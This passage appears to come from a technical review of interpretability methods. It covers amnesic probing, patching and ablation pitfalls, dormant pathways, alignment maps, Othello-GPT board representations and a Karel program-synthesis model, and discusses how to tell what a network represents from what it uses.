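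Elazar and colleagues used a second control to check whether they had removed only the intended property. They gave the true label back to the model and retrained the output layer. Accuracy returned to 97.3% for the 12 tags but only to 73.8% for grammatical relations, so removing grammatical relations had also destroyed other information.

*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) repeated the experiment with two newer removal methods. Both hid the properties from a linear probe about as well as the original procedure, but damaged the model much less. Some of the large losses in the table therefore come from both the removal method and BERT's use of the property.

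### Readable in one layer, used in another

The reverse mismatch can also occur, where a hidden state affects the network's output although a probe can decode little from it. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found both kinds of mismatch in a vision transformer that counts objects. A vision transformer cuts an image into squares and treats each square as a token. An additional token, CLS, collects information from the others, and the network uses it to classify the image. Huang and Chang trained a 12-layer network to count between one and ten black shapes, which it did without error.

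One experiment used an image of two shapes, A and B, and the same image without B. It patched shape A's hidden state from the two-shape image into the run on the one-shape image. In the middle layers, this changed the answer from one to two, even though shape A looks the same in both images. Shape A's hidden state evidently contained some information about the total count, although probes on the shapes' tokens recovered the count poorly at that depth. In the last layers, these probes exceeded 90% accuracy, but patching the tokens no longer changed the answer.

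The probe has to give the exact count from a single token, while a patch needs only enough information to push the answer in one direction, which may explain the results in the middle layers. Patching one shape's token from an image with three shapes into a version with only that shape raised the answer from one to two, never to three.

Likewise, a probe for the count on the CLS token reached 90% in the middle layers, but patching the token changed the answer only in the last layers. Huang and Chang suggest that attention continues to write information from the other tokens into CLS after the patch. The count in the middle layers might therefore contribute to the answer even though replacing it alone does not change the answer.

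*Encoded Early, Used Late* (Okamoto and Sarti, 2026) reports a wider gap in Llama-3.3-70B, a language model with 80 layers. The model played both sides of 28 conversations about research plans. The characters ranged from high-school student to professor but never stated their level of expertise. Just before the model wrote each turn, a probe predicted the other character's level from the hidden state. Its accuracy peaked at 79% at layer 8, compared with 25% for guessing, and fell to near chance by layer 40.

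For the intervention, they took pairs of conversations that differed in the partner's level and added the difference between the two hidden states to one of the runs. They measured the effect of this edit as

E = (p_patched − p_target) / (p_source − p_target)

where p is a last-layer probe's confidence that the partner has the level from the source conversation. The effect was 0.01 for an edit at layer 8, 0.86 at layer 36 and above 0.90 from layer 40. Random vectors of the same length produced no comparable rise.

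This experiment shows that an edit at layer 8 fades before the last layer. It is less clear that the model begins to use the partner's expertise around layer 36. The effect measures whether the edit reaches another probe, which reads a layer where the partner's level is barely decodable. Since layers only add to the hidden state, a late edit may reach that probe nearly intact even if nothing uses it, and an edit at the last layer has an effect of about 1 by design.

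The evidence from the model's output is also hard to interpret. Late edits replaced about a third of the five most likely next tokens, but Okamoto and Sarti measured a difference of only about 10⁻⁸ between the full next-token distributions. The gap is also between layers of a finished model, not between training steps.

### Interventions that miss a variable in use

An intervention on a variable may change nothing even though the network uses that variable, for example because the network holds several copies of it. When Elazar and colleagues removed information about the 12 part-of-speech tags from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on the following layers came within 6 to 13 points of their usual accuracy. The later layers had apparently rebuilt the property from traces that a linear classifier couldn't detect.

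Another attention layer can also carry a copy of the information. Sharma and colleagues trained small networks to match a verb to its subject in template sentences. In three of four training runs, blocking attention from the verb to the subject in the second layer reduced accuracy to chance. In the fourth, some of the information passed through the first layer, and accuracy collapsed only when they blocked this attention in both layers.

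To control for redundancy, researchers can edit all copies of the variable together, as they do when they change the board state in several layers of Othello-GPT, and then fit a new probe later in the network to confirm that the variable has not returned. This control doesn't cover components that are inactive until another fails. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) cites evidence that large language models contain such backups.

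An edit in the wrong layer can also miss the variable. The bracket probes for depth and distance read the hidden states after the second layer, when only the output layer remains, so removing directions there can't show whether attention used them earlier.

Sharma and colleagues also tested whether attention uses the probe's directions. An attention score is the product of a query vector from the current position and a key vector from an earlier one. When they removed the directions from the queries and keys, the attention weight on the matching bracket fell by 0.78 with 8 dimensions removed and by 0.89 with 32. They conclude that attention probably uses these directions, which had seemed unused. They report no control with random directions for this test, and removing any 32 of the 64 dimensions might disrupt attention. Still, their main result, that the output layer makes little use of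 depth and distance, needs qualifying because the attention layers may use the same directions.

An ablation can miss a variable that the network certainly uses, and the top of the stack is an example. The network predicts nearly every closing bracket correctly, and its output layer receives only the last hidden state, so that state must contain the bracket type and the output layer must use it. Yet removing the direction a probe found for the top of the stack had a much smaller effect than blocking attention.

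Sharma and colleagues take this to mean that the network uses the variable in its attention rather than in the hidden state. An incomplete ablation seems more likely. A probe for 20 types of bracket has 20 sets of weights, and the information may remain in directions that the ablation did not remove. Researchers can check for this with a positive control, applying the same ablation to a variable that the network must be using. If the ablation fails there, its failure on other variables is only weak evidence that the network doesn't use them.

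Finally, the edit may be too small to change the output. The formula for removing directions multiplies the part of the hidden state along those directions by 1 − α. Suppose a network stores an open door as +1 and a shut one as −1, and the output depends only on the sign. With α = 0.5, the values become +0.5 and −0.5, so no output changes. With α = 1, both values become 0 and the information is lost, and with α = 2, the two values swap.

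The remedy is to raise the strength of the edit in steps, compare the results with those of random edits of the same size, and confirm with a separate probe that the hidden state has reached the intended value. Comparisons across training need particular care because a steering vector of fixed length may be large relative to the hidden states at one checkpoint and small at another.

### Edits that create unnatural states

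Interventions can also make an unused signal look used. Removing a component may push a hidden state far from any that the network produces on real inputs, and the output may then change because the later layers malfunction. One safeguard is to compare the effect with that of random edits of equal size. Another is patching, which inserts values that the network computed itself.

Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, combined ablation and patching on an arithmetic task. Their transformers received a number N, a base B and a digit position D, and had to output one digit of N written in base B:

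y = ⌊N / Bᴰ⌋ mod B

The brackets ⌊ ⌋ mean rounding down. For N = 255, B = 16 and D = 1, the answer is 15. The networks got 99.8% of new examples right.

The formula suggests a calculation in stages, and linear probes appeared to detect those stages. At the token for D, a probe predicted N / Bᴰ with an R² of 0.96, while a linear fit to N, B and D reached only 0.50. But much of the probe's accuracy was already present at step 0, and training closed at most a third of the remaining gap to perfect prediction.

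To test whether the output depends on the quotient, Darade and Thorat first blocked attention from the output positions to the token for D. Accuracy fell to 32%, so the output depends on this connection, but the connection could be transmitting either the quotient or just D.

They then kept the connection but replaced the values it carried with those from a run on another input. If the connection carried the quotient, changing N, B or D should change the answer. When the other input differed only in N or only in B, the network gave its original answer every time. When it differed only in D, the network gave the answer for the other input 99.8% of the time. So the connection transmits D, and the output positions don't receive the quotient from that token, even though it is decodable there.

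A patched state can still be unnatural because it combines parts from two inputs. This risk is greatest when researchers replace only a few directions within a component.

### Dormant pathways

Makelov and colleagues showed that patching a direction can change the output exactly as expected even though the network never uses that direction. Their simplest example is a network with three hidden units. It turns an input x into the hidden state (x, 0, x) and calculates the output as

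y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x

The first unit is called disconnected because it varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second is called dormant because it could affect the output but is always zero. Only the third unit carries the signal from the input to the output.

Suppose we now patch from a run with an input of 5 into a run with an input of 1, along the direction halfway between the first two units. The hidden states are (5, 0, 5) and (1, 0, 1), and their difference along that direction is (2, 2, 0). Adding this to the second state gives (3, 2, 1), so the output becomes 2·2 + 1 = 5. The network now behaves as if the input were 5, although the patch did not change the unit that normally carries the input. Instead, the patch transferred the difference between the inputs from the disconnected unit to the dormant one.

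The labels are partly arbitrary in a network this small, as Makelov and colleagues acknowledge, because rotating the three axes can make the patched direction the one that carries the signal. In a real transformer, such a rotation would have to mix separate components.

Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 Small. Each test sentence introduces two people, such as Mary and John, then names John again as the person giving something away, and stops before naming the recipient. The model should continue with "Mary". An earlier analysis had identified the attention heads that carry information about which name to avoid, and found no significant role for the MLP in layer 8. They nevertheless searched that MLP for a direction that would make the model favour the wrong name. The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the correct name, measured as the difference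 between the two names' output scores. A reduction above 100% means that the model favours the wrong name on average. For comparison, the last column gives the results for a direction in the full hidden state after layer 8.

| What was patched | MLP in layer 8 | Hidden state after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The direction found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
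| All dimensions | −8% | 123.6% |

The direction in the MLP seems to control nearly half of the preference, but most of this effect vanishes without the disconnected part, which can't influence the output by itself. Patching the whole MLP slightly strengthens the correct answer. The direction in the hidden state passes both checks and closely resembles the direction to which the later attention heads are most sensitive.

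These comparisons control for a dormant pathway. One removes the part of the direction that has no effect on later layers, and the other patches the entire component. Makelov and colleagues also replaced the MLP's weights with random matrices and found a direction with an even stronger effect, so an intervention can succeed in a component that has learned nothing. A successful patch at an early checkpoint therefore may not show that the network had begun to use the variable.

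### Maps flexible enough to fit any network

An interchange intervention tests a whole hypothesis about how a network solves a task. The researcher writes the hypothesis as an algorithm with an intermediate variable and runs the network on two inputs, a base and a source. The researcher then replaces the part of the base run's hidden state that supposedly holds the variable with the corresponding part from the source run, and checks whether the network's output matches what the algorithm would produce after the same replacement.

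For the task with two names, the variable could record whether the sentence repeats the first name or the second. "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" repeats the second name, so the answer is Juana. If the source sentence repeats its first name, the intervention should change the answer to Kristi. Interchange accuracy is the share of these interventions that give the predicted answer.

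A variable rarely occupies a few neurons of its own, so researchers first apply an invertible function φ, called an alignment map, which rearranges the hidden state. They exchange some of the rearranged coordinates and then reverse the map:

h′ = φ⁻¹(φ(h_base), with the chosen coordinates taken from φ(h_source))

They train φ to maximise interchange accuracy while the network stays fixed. Usually φ is a rotation, which is linear, but the definition does not require φ to be linear.

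Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if φ is unrestricted, any algorithm that solves the task can be matched perfectly to any network that solves it, so the test cannot show which algorithm the network uses. The proof assumes fairly mild conditions, mainly that different inputs give different hidden states and that every layer has some hidden state leading to each possible output. The hidden states then identify the inputs, so an unrestricted map can look up the pair of inputs and choose a hidden state that produces the required answer. This argument parallels the one that an unrestricted probe finds every variable at step 0. Tiago Pimentel, a co-author of the paper, had recommended in 2020 using the most powerful probe available.

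The theorem assumes a network that can do the task, but this wasn't necessary in experiments. Sutter and colleagues trained non-linear maps on Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, and interchange accuracy reached 100% on models with random weights. An untrained model can't complete the sentences, so the map must have supplied the solution.

The date that such a test gives depends on how flexible the map is. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task at around step 3,000. With an eight-layer non-linear map, interchange accuracy was nearly perfect at every checkpoint from step 0, so the algorithm would seem to be present about 3,000 steps before the model began to learn the task. Simpler non-linear maps reached perfect accuracy only later in training. With a linear map, interchange accuracy roughly followed the model's own accuracy, and the apparent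 lead largely disappeared.

Sutter and colleagues say they can't formally justify their intuition that the linear map can be trusted for this reason. A linear map sometimes exceeded the network's own accuracy too, so it may also learn part of the task.

The first control is therefore to train the same kind of map on the step-0 network, with the same amount of data, and to count only the accuracy above that level. The second is to test the map on examples outside its training data. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, interchange accuracy was low, which suggests that the non-linear map had memorised how to handle particular names. But this test doesn't catch every false positive. Makelov and colleagues tested their direction in GPT-2's MLP on new names, objects and sentence templates, and it still shifted the model's preference by 46.7%.

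## Board states in Othello-GPT

In the bracket task, one variable, the top of the stack, determines which closing bracket can come next. A board game has many more variables, and most of them matter only at certain moments. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained Othello-GPT, a small transformer, to continue lists of Othello moves.

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each new disc must trap a straight line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change colour. Four discs occupy the centre squares at the start, so Li and colleagues wrote each game as a list of up to 60 tokens, each naming the square where a player placed a disc. The tokens don't record who moved or which discs changed colour, so the network never receives the board itself.

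The network has eight layers and 512-dimensional hidden states. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal in only 0.01% of positions, compared with 93.29% for the untrained network. The network can't have memorised the games, because another copy, which Li and colleagues trained on games that never began with C5, one of the four possible opening moves, still had an error rate of only 0.02% on ordinary games. A copy trained on about 112,000 championship games made illegal predictions 5.17% of the time.

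These figures count only the network's top prediction. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, measured the total probability the network gives to illegal moves and found that it rises during the game, to 7.1% at move 58. A competence threshold based on this total could therefore give a later date than one based on the top prediction.

### Probes for black, white and empty

Li and colleagues fitted probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. Always guessing "empty" gives an error rate of 47%. The table shows the error rates of linear probes and of probes with one hidden layer.

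| Layer | Linear, untrained network | Linear, trained network | Hidden layer, untrained network | Hidden layer, trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.7% | 21.9% | 25.5% | 11.3% |
| 3 | 27.6% | 20.4% | 25.5% | 4.8% |
| 5 | 28.3% | 21.1% | 26.0% | 2.4% |
| 7 | 28.7% | 22.2% | 26.2% | 1.7% |
| 8 | 28.9% | 23.1% | 26.4% | 4.6% |

Training lowered the linear probe's error by only five to seven percentage points. The nonlinear probe improved far more, and its error of about 26% on the untrained network shows that it can't compute the board from the moves by itself. Li and colleagues concluded that Othello-GPT represents the board nonlinearly.

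### Flipping a square in the hidden state

To test whether the network uses this representation, Li and colleagues changed the colour of one disc in the hidden state and checked whether the predicted moves changed accordingly. They kept the probe fixed and adjusted the hidden state x by gradient descent until the probe read the altered board B′:

x ← x − α ∂L(p(x), B′)/∂x

Here p(x) is the probe's prediction, L measures how far it is from B′, and α is the step size.

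The researchers edited the hidden state only at the most recent move, in every layer from 4 to 8. A single edit is rarely enough because attention in the next layer brings in information from earlier moves, which still reflects the original board. In one example, an edit in layer 5 had vanished by layer 6, but the new colour persisted when they repeated the edit in later layers. The starting layer also matters because layers before the fourth don't yet represent the board reliably, and starting too late leaves the network too few layers to work out the new legal moves.

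The test used 1,000 positions that can occur in legal play and 1,000 that can't. For an altered board with N legal moves, Li and colleagues took the network's N highest-scoring moves and counted the illegal moves among them plus the legal moves missing from them. The average number of errors was 0.12 for the possible positions and 0.06 for the impossible ones, compared with 2.68 and 2.59 without an edit. Each illegal move in the top N displaces a legal one, so it counts as two errors. With the edit, the network therefore got every move right in at least 94% of the possible positions and at least 97% of the impossible ones.

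Li and colleagues compared these edits with no edit, but not with random edits of the same size. This omission matters less here than in an ablation study, because random damage could lower accuracy but would hardly ever produce the exact set of legal moves for a chosen board. They also optimised the edits to change the probe's reading rather than the network's output, so the result is less likely to come from dormant pathways, which can mislead a search for effective directions.

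### From black and white to mine and yours

The board state had appeared to be represented nonlinearly because of how the discs were labelled. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) used the same trained network but labelled each disc by whether it belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), instead of by colour. A black disc is "mine" when black is about to move and "yours" one move later, even if it hasn't been flipped. Linear probes reached about 75% accuracy with the colour labels, compared with 90.9% in the first layer and 99.6% in the best layer with the new labels.

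Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, found nearly the same with a network they trained themselves. Their linear probes had an accuracy of 74.9% to 75.8% in all eight layers with colour labels. With relative labels, accuracy rose from 90.8% in the first layer to 99.5% in the last three.

A little algebra shows why the labels make such a difference. Let s be +1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is. For an occupied square, let m be +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours". The disc's colour c, with +1 for black and −1 for white, is then

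c = s · m

A disc is black if s and m have the same sign and white if their signs differ. If the hidden state encodes s and m along two separate directions, the four combinations form the corners of a square, with the two black cases at opposite corners, so no straight line separates black from white. A probe with a hidden layer can multiply s by m, which explains why Li and colleagues' nonlinear probes succeeded.

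With colour labels, the linear probe's score is close to what it would be if the probe could detect only which squares are occupied. About 47% of squares hold a disc, so a probe that identified every empty square and assigned disc colours at random would have an error rate of 23.5%. On trained networks, the linear probes of Li and colleagues and of Hazineh and colleagues had error rates of 20.4% to 25.1%. The error rate for the first layer of the untrained network was 26.7%, which isn't much worse, because a square is occupied as soon as its token appears in the list of moves. Nanda and colleagues traced how the trained network computes whether a square is occupied. Their probe distinguished empty squares from occupied ones with 76.8% accuracy before the first attention layer and 98.9% directly after it.

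The relative labels also fit how the network processes the game. Nanda and colleagues found some attention heads that attend only to the current player's moves and others only to the opponent's.

Linear directions also made the intervention simpler. To flip a disc, Nanda and colleagues added the probe's direction for "mine" or "yours" to the hidden state in each layer. This edit gave 0.10 errors on average, compared with 0.12 for the gradient method and 2.72 without an edit. Adding the "empty" direction to erase a disc gave 0.02 errors.

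Later work has reproduced the main findings in other settings. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) recovered the board layout from seven types of language model with up to 99% accuracy. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained networks on pairs of games with different rules, such as ordinary Othello and a version that removes trapped discs instead of flipping them. A direction fitted on one game changed the predicted moves in the other almost as effectively as that game's own direction.

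### How a label scheme shifts an onset

In the finished Othello-GPT, a linear probe for black, white and empty squares reaches at most 79.6% accuracy. A researcher who had followed this probe through training, with the threshold for onset set at 90%, would have found no onset and concluded that the network learned to play legally without representing the board. When squares are instead labeled relative to the player whose turn it is, a linear probe passes 90% in the finished network's first layer.

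Using the wrong labels can also lead a researcher to date the board representation too late, rather than miss it entirely. A network might represent pieces as "mine" and "yours" early in training and only later compute their absolute colours from this. The colour probe would succeed only from that later point, and the researcher would mistake it for the time when the network first represented the board.

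A nonlinear probe partly protects against choosing the wrong label scheme because it can translate one scheme into the other. Li and colleagues' nonlinear probe reached 88.7% accuracy in the first layer even with colour labels. But such a probe can also memorise more and compute more by itself. Fitting separate linear probes to black's turns and white's turns makes the choice of scheme irrelevant, because the two schemes are equivalent within each group.

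Nanda and colleagues describe the episode as a warning against projecting human preconceptions onto a network. They also give the example of a hypothetical neuron whose activity equals the square of the distance between two objects. The neuron represents distance nonlinearly, but it linearly represents squared distance, the quantity in Newton's law of gravity. A probe's failure to find one version of a variable is therefore weak evidence that the network doesn't represent the variable.

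Trying many label schemes and reporting the one that succeeds earliest would make the onset look too early. Each scheme also needs its own step-0 baseline, and the baseline for relative labels is doubtful. Nanda and colleagues' probes reached only 34% to 37% accuracy on a random network, although always guessing "empty" would score about 53%. A random network preserves information about which squares are occupied, which helps a probe equally under both schemes, so a well-fitted probe should score far higher. The low scores probably reflect how the probes were fitted, and they make the rise during training look larger than it was.

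### Network depth and interventions

A network can also contain a linear representation of the board without using it. Hazineh and colleagues trained networks with one to eight layers and one or eight attention heads. Even the smallest, with one layer and one head, chose a legal move about 95% of the time, and the others did so 98.6% to 99.9% of the time. First-layer probes had similar accuracy in networks with one, four and eight layers.

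For the intervention, Hazineh and colleagues chose two possible next moves from the same position. They ran the network on the second move, then changed its hidden state in one layer so that the probe decoded the board that the first move would have produced. If the network uses the board state in that layer, its output scores should then resemble those it gives after the first move. They averaged the results over 50 games.

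The edit had no such effect in the one-layer network. It worked about as well in a network with four layers and one head as in the one with eight layers and eight heads. It was most effective in the middle layers and early in the game. It had no effect in the last two layers of the largest network, although the probes were near their most accurate there.

Hazineh and colleagues conclude that shallow networks represent the board without using it to choose moves. The rules of Othello suggest a more specific explanation. A move is legal if, in at least one direction, a line of the opponent's discs leads to one of the player's own. Checking this requires combining the states of several squares, which a single matrix cannot do. In the one-layer network, only the output layer, which is a single matrix, comes after the edited hidden state, so the network could hardly have used the board in that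 state to determine the legal moves, however accurately a probe could read it. The same limitation may explain why edits fail in the last layers of the deeper network.

So the one-layer network must find legal moves without first working out the board state. It would probably count as having a board representation at a threshold of 90% probe accuracy, and it would count as competent at a threshold of 90% legal moves, but the experiment found no causal link between the representation and the competence.

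In the eight-layer network, researchers have identified some components that use the board state. In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), Singh, Wen and colleagues fitted small decision trees to predict each neuron's activity from the board state. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variance for 913 of 2,048 neurons. Many of these neurons respond to a pattern that makes a move legal, such as a diagonal line of discs ending at a given square.

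Singh and colleagues then set the neurons for one pattern to zero. Outside the sixteen central squares, the probability of the corresponding move fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of positions where that pattern made the move legal, but in only 0.76% of positions where a different pattern did. The tenfold difference shows that the neurons contribute to the particular rule they respond to. But the move stayed fairly likely in most positions, so the network must have other ways of predicting it.

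Nanda and colleagues found signs that, in the second half of the game, Othello-GPT can also predict moves without first computing the board. They applied the output layer to each layer's hidden state to find the first layer where the predicted moves were correct, and compared it with the first layer from which their probes read all 64 squares correctly. From about move 30 onwards, the moves were sometimes correct in an earlier layer than the board, and this became more common towards the end. The pattern remained when they required only 90% of the squares to be correct, or only the squares that made each move legal. When few empty squares are left, most of them are likely to be legal moves, so simpler rules may be enough to predict them. Still, editing the board representation after move 30 changed the predicted moves as intended, with 0.11 errors on average compared with 1.99 without an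 edit, so the network apparently uses both methods.

### Why squares that don't affect the next move are represented

Othello-GPT is trained only to predict the next move. Many discs have no effect on which moves are legal, yet probes can still decode the squares they occupy. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) examines which part of the training signal produces such representations.

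At each training step, the network's weights change according to the gradient of the loss, which shows how a small change in each weight would affect the prediction errors. Rofin and colleagues consider the hidden state at one layer k and position i and divide the gradient into three parts. Let Lⱼ be the loss for the prediction made at position j. Let ∇Lⱼ be its full gradient and ∇Lⱼ* the gradient computed as if the chosen hidden state were a constant, so that no training signal passes through it. The parts are

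direct = ∇Lᵢ − ∇Lᵢ*

pre-cached = Σⱼ≠ᵢ (∇Lⱼ − ∇Lⱼ*)

shared = Σⱼ ∇Lⱼ*

The starred terms cancel, so the three parts add up exactly to the full gradient.

The direct part passes through the hidden state to the prediction of the next move. The pre-cached part passes through it to later predictions, which depend on it because attention at later positions can fetch information from position i. If a disc won't matter until five moves later, this part can train the network to store the disc's state in advance. The shared part doesn't pass through the chosen hidden state, but it affects that state because a transformer applies the same weights at every position. Weights trained to compute a square's state at positions where it matters will also compute it at other positions, which Rofin and colleagues call circuit sharing.

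Rofin and colleagues first tested the idea on small tasks. In one, a network received ten random tokens and then had to output the token that had most often followed the letter A. During the random part, recording whether the preceding token was A doesn't help the network predict the next token, but it needs this information later. They also used myopic training, which removes the pre-cached part by blocking the gradient between each prediction and the hidden states at earlier positions. Information can still flow forwards, but training doesn't adjust earlier hidden states to help later predictions. Ordinary two-layer networks reached 99% accuracy, while myopic networks reached only 76%.

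Rofin and colleagues trained a six-layer network on 5.12 million random Othello games for 5,000 steps. They counted a square as useful if changing the colour of its disc would change the set of legal moves. Probes decoded useful squares better than useless ones in every layer, and the gap widened with depth.

To find out where the representations came from, they fitted linear probes to the finished network and then repeated the training run with the same initial weights and the same order of games. For a probe direction w, they measured how far the hidden state r still was from its final value r* along that direction:

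R = ½ (⟨w, r⟩ − ⟨w, r*⟩)²

The influence of each part of the gradient is the total amount by which it reduced R over all training steps. A positive value means that the part moved the representation towards its final form. The table gives 95% confidence intervals.

| Part of the gradient | Useful squares | Useless squares |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-cached | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
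| Shared | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |
| All three | 12.14 to 19.05 | 4.42 to 10.07 |

For useless squares, the direct influence is indistinguishable from zero, as expected, while the pre-cached and shared influences are positive. The shared influence seems to be the largest, with an interval midpoint of 6.4, compared with 1.8 for the pre-cached influence. Othello-GPT may therefore represent useless squares mainly because it uses the same weights at every position, and less because representing them helps it predict later moves.

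These results come from a single training run, so the intervals don't measure how much the influences vary between runs. Rofin and colleagues also measured the influences only for the 16 central squares and at every fourth move, and found them noisy across positions.

Myopic training provides a separate test of pre-caching in Othello. Probes read the board much less accurately from the myopic network than from the ordinary one, but the myopic network's training was less stable and it never became as good at predicting legal moves. The weaker board representation might have contributed to the poorer predictions, or both might result from poor training in general. Rofin and colleagues tested circuit sharing directly in the small tasks by giving early and late positions separate weights. For Othello, the evidence for sharing comes only from the influence measurements.

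### Boards that allow the same moves

The weaker representation of useless squares may help explain why Othello networks sometimes behave as if they had only part of the board. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* by training networks further on small new tasks. For each task, they randomly assigned a 0 or a 1 to every board and trained the network on a few examples. A network that generalises according to the board should give the same answer for two games that lead to the same board, and often different answers for games that lead to different boards.

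The first score, for treating identical boards alike, was 0.70 for a transformer already trained on Othello and 0.71 for one that started from random weights, where 1 is perfect. The second score, for telling different boards apart, was 0.62 for the Othello-trained transformer and 0.84 for the other. Learning to predict legal moves had made the network more likely to treat different boards as the same, and it did so more often when the boards had the same legal moves. In another test, Vafa and colleagues trained Mamba, a non-transformer network, to output the whole board. Its boards often contained errors but still implied the correct set of legal moves.

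Rofin and colleagues attribute this pattern to the direct part of the gradient, which supports useful squares but not useless ones. The explanation fits well, but one study used a linear probe to measure what can be extracted from an existing hidden state, while the other used new tasks to measure what the network learns most readily when its weights change. A network could represent a useless square accurately and still generalise mostly from the legal moves.

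Rofin and colleagues also cite an earlier result as evidence of fragility, but that result depends heavily on the training data. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested whether Li and colleagues' networks predicted the same next moves after different openings that led to the same board. The network trained on championship games failed for most pairs of openings, while the one trained on random games did well. When they replaced some of the networks' moves with other legal ones, the championship network soon made illegal moves, but the random-games network continued to play almost perfectly.

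Rofin and colleagues trained on random games, so their measurements don't directly explain the failure of the championship network. That network saw fewer than 1% as many games as the network trained on random games, and its games followed human strategy, so either difference could be responsible. Its board was also harder to decode, and its lowest nonlinear probe error was 9.4%, compared with 1.7% for the network trained on random games. The successful edits by Li and colleagues and by Nanda and colleagues are therefore evidence of a causal board representation in the network trained on random games, but not in every network that plays Othello.

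### What is known about the order in training

No study appears to have tracked the results of both board probes and interventions throughout Othello-GPT's training. Hazineh and colleagues recorded the share of legal moves during training, but they probed and edited only finished networks. Rofin and colleagues followed a whole training run, but used directions taken from the end of it. An early checkpoint may represent the board along different directions, which their measure would not detect.

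Chawla and colleagues found such a difference within a single network, which they trained on both ordinary Othello and a copy of the game with scrambled tokens. The probe directions for the two games were almost unrelated, with a cosine similarity of 0.03, where 1 means identical. After a suitable rotation, the similarity rose to 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random directions. The network represented both boards in the same way up to a rotation, but a probe for one would have missed the other, so probes need to be refitted at every checkpoint.

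The available measurements cover only the start and end of training. At step 0, 93% of the network's top moves are illegal, and probes recover little more than which squares are occupied. At the end, nearly all its moves are legal, probes recover the whole board, and editing the network's internal representation of the board changes its moves. The board could therefore have become decodable before the network learned to play legally, after it did, or at about the same time.

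Finished one-layer networks can play legal moves 95% of the time without using the decoded board, so a deeper network might also reach a high score before it begins to use the board. The board can also be fairly decodable in one-layer networks without being used, so decodability might come before use as well. These results make both orders more plausible but don't establish either, because a shallow network at the end of training differs from a deep network early in training.

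The direct part of Rofin and colleagues' gradients passes through the hidden state to the next prediction, so it is zero if that prediction doesn't depend on the hidden state. Its positive influence on useful squares suggests that the network was already using information from these hidden states while their representation of the board was still improving. This would make it less likely that the network represented the board for a long period without using that representation. However, the shared part was just as large, and it doesn't require the next prediction to depend on the hidden state.

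Repeating the existing intervention at every checkpoint would not reliably show when the network starts using its board representation, because an edit counts as successful only if the network then predicts the legal moves for the altered board. A network that can't yet predict legal moves for ordinary boards would fail this test even if its predictions already depended on its board representation, so the test could never detect causal use before the network learned to predict legal moves. A fairer test would compare the checkpoint's predictions after the edit with the predictions it makes, mistakes included, for a real game that leads to the altered board.

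## Program states in a model trained on Karel code

The Othello studies compare the start of training with the end. Jin and Rinard (2023), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, tracked a probe through the stages in between in a language model that writes short programs. To control for the possibility that the probe itself computes the variable, they devised a test in which they change the meanings of the programs' instructions and refit the probe.

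### The robot and the training text

Karel is a teaching language from the 1970s in which programs steer a robot around a grid. Jin and Rinard's version uses an eight-by-eight grid in which some squares hold obstacles or markers. It has five instructions: move advances the robot one square unless an obstacle blocks it, turnRight and turnLeft rotate it by 90 degrees, and putMarker and pickMarker add and remove a marker on its square. Programs have no loops or conditions, so each instruction produces exactly one new state of the grid.

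The training set contained 500,000 random programs of six to ten instructions. Jin and Rinard ran each program on five random grids and wrote out every grid before and after the run, with one token per square. Each training example consists of these five pairs of grids followed by the program, so it shows where the robot starts and finishes but not where it is in between.

The researchers trained a transformer with 350 million parameters to predict the next token of this text. To test the model, they gave it five pairs of starting and final grids from a new program and had it write a program. The model's program counted as correct if it turned each starting grid into the matching final grid, even if it differed from the original program. By the end of training, 92.4% of the model's programs were correct.

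### Probes for the states in between

While the model wrote a program, Jin and Rinard executed it one instruction at a time on the five starting grids. They paired the hidden state from which the model produced each instruction with the grids after that instruction had run. The "current" state in their results therefore already includes the effect of the instruction the model is about to write. They averaged each hidden state over all layers, which left 1,024 numbers.

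The probes predicted the robot's direction, its position relative to the starting square, and whether it faced an obstacle. The score, which Jin and Rinard call semantic content, is the geometric mean of the three accuracies:

semantic content = (a_direction · a_position · a_obstacle)^(1/3)

At the end of training, it was 63.2% for a linear probe, 79.1% for a probe with one hidden layer and 82.3% for a probe with two.

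Recall from the training text does not seem to fully explain these results. The final grid of one program can match an intermediate grid of another, but every training program had at least six instructions, so the text never showed a grid after only one to five. The largest probe still predicted the direction with 87% to 89% accuracy at those depths. Recall may play some part, because the linear probe's accuracy for direction rose from 51.5% after five instructions to 59.9% after six.

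### Three phases of training

Jin and Rinard fitted new probes every 4,000 steps of a run of about 76,000. They divide the run into three phases.

| Phase | Share of training | Correct programs | Semantic content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Babbling | 0 to 50% | about 10% | noisy, sometimes high |
| Syntax acquisition | 50% to 75% | 10% to 25% | falls to its minimum |
| Semantics acquisition | 75% to 100% | 25% to over 90% | rises steadily |

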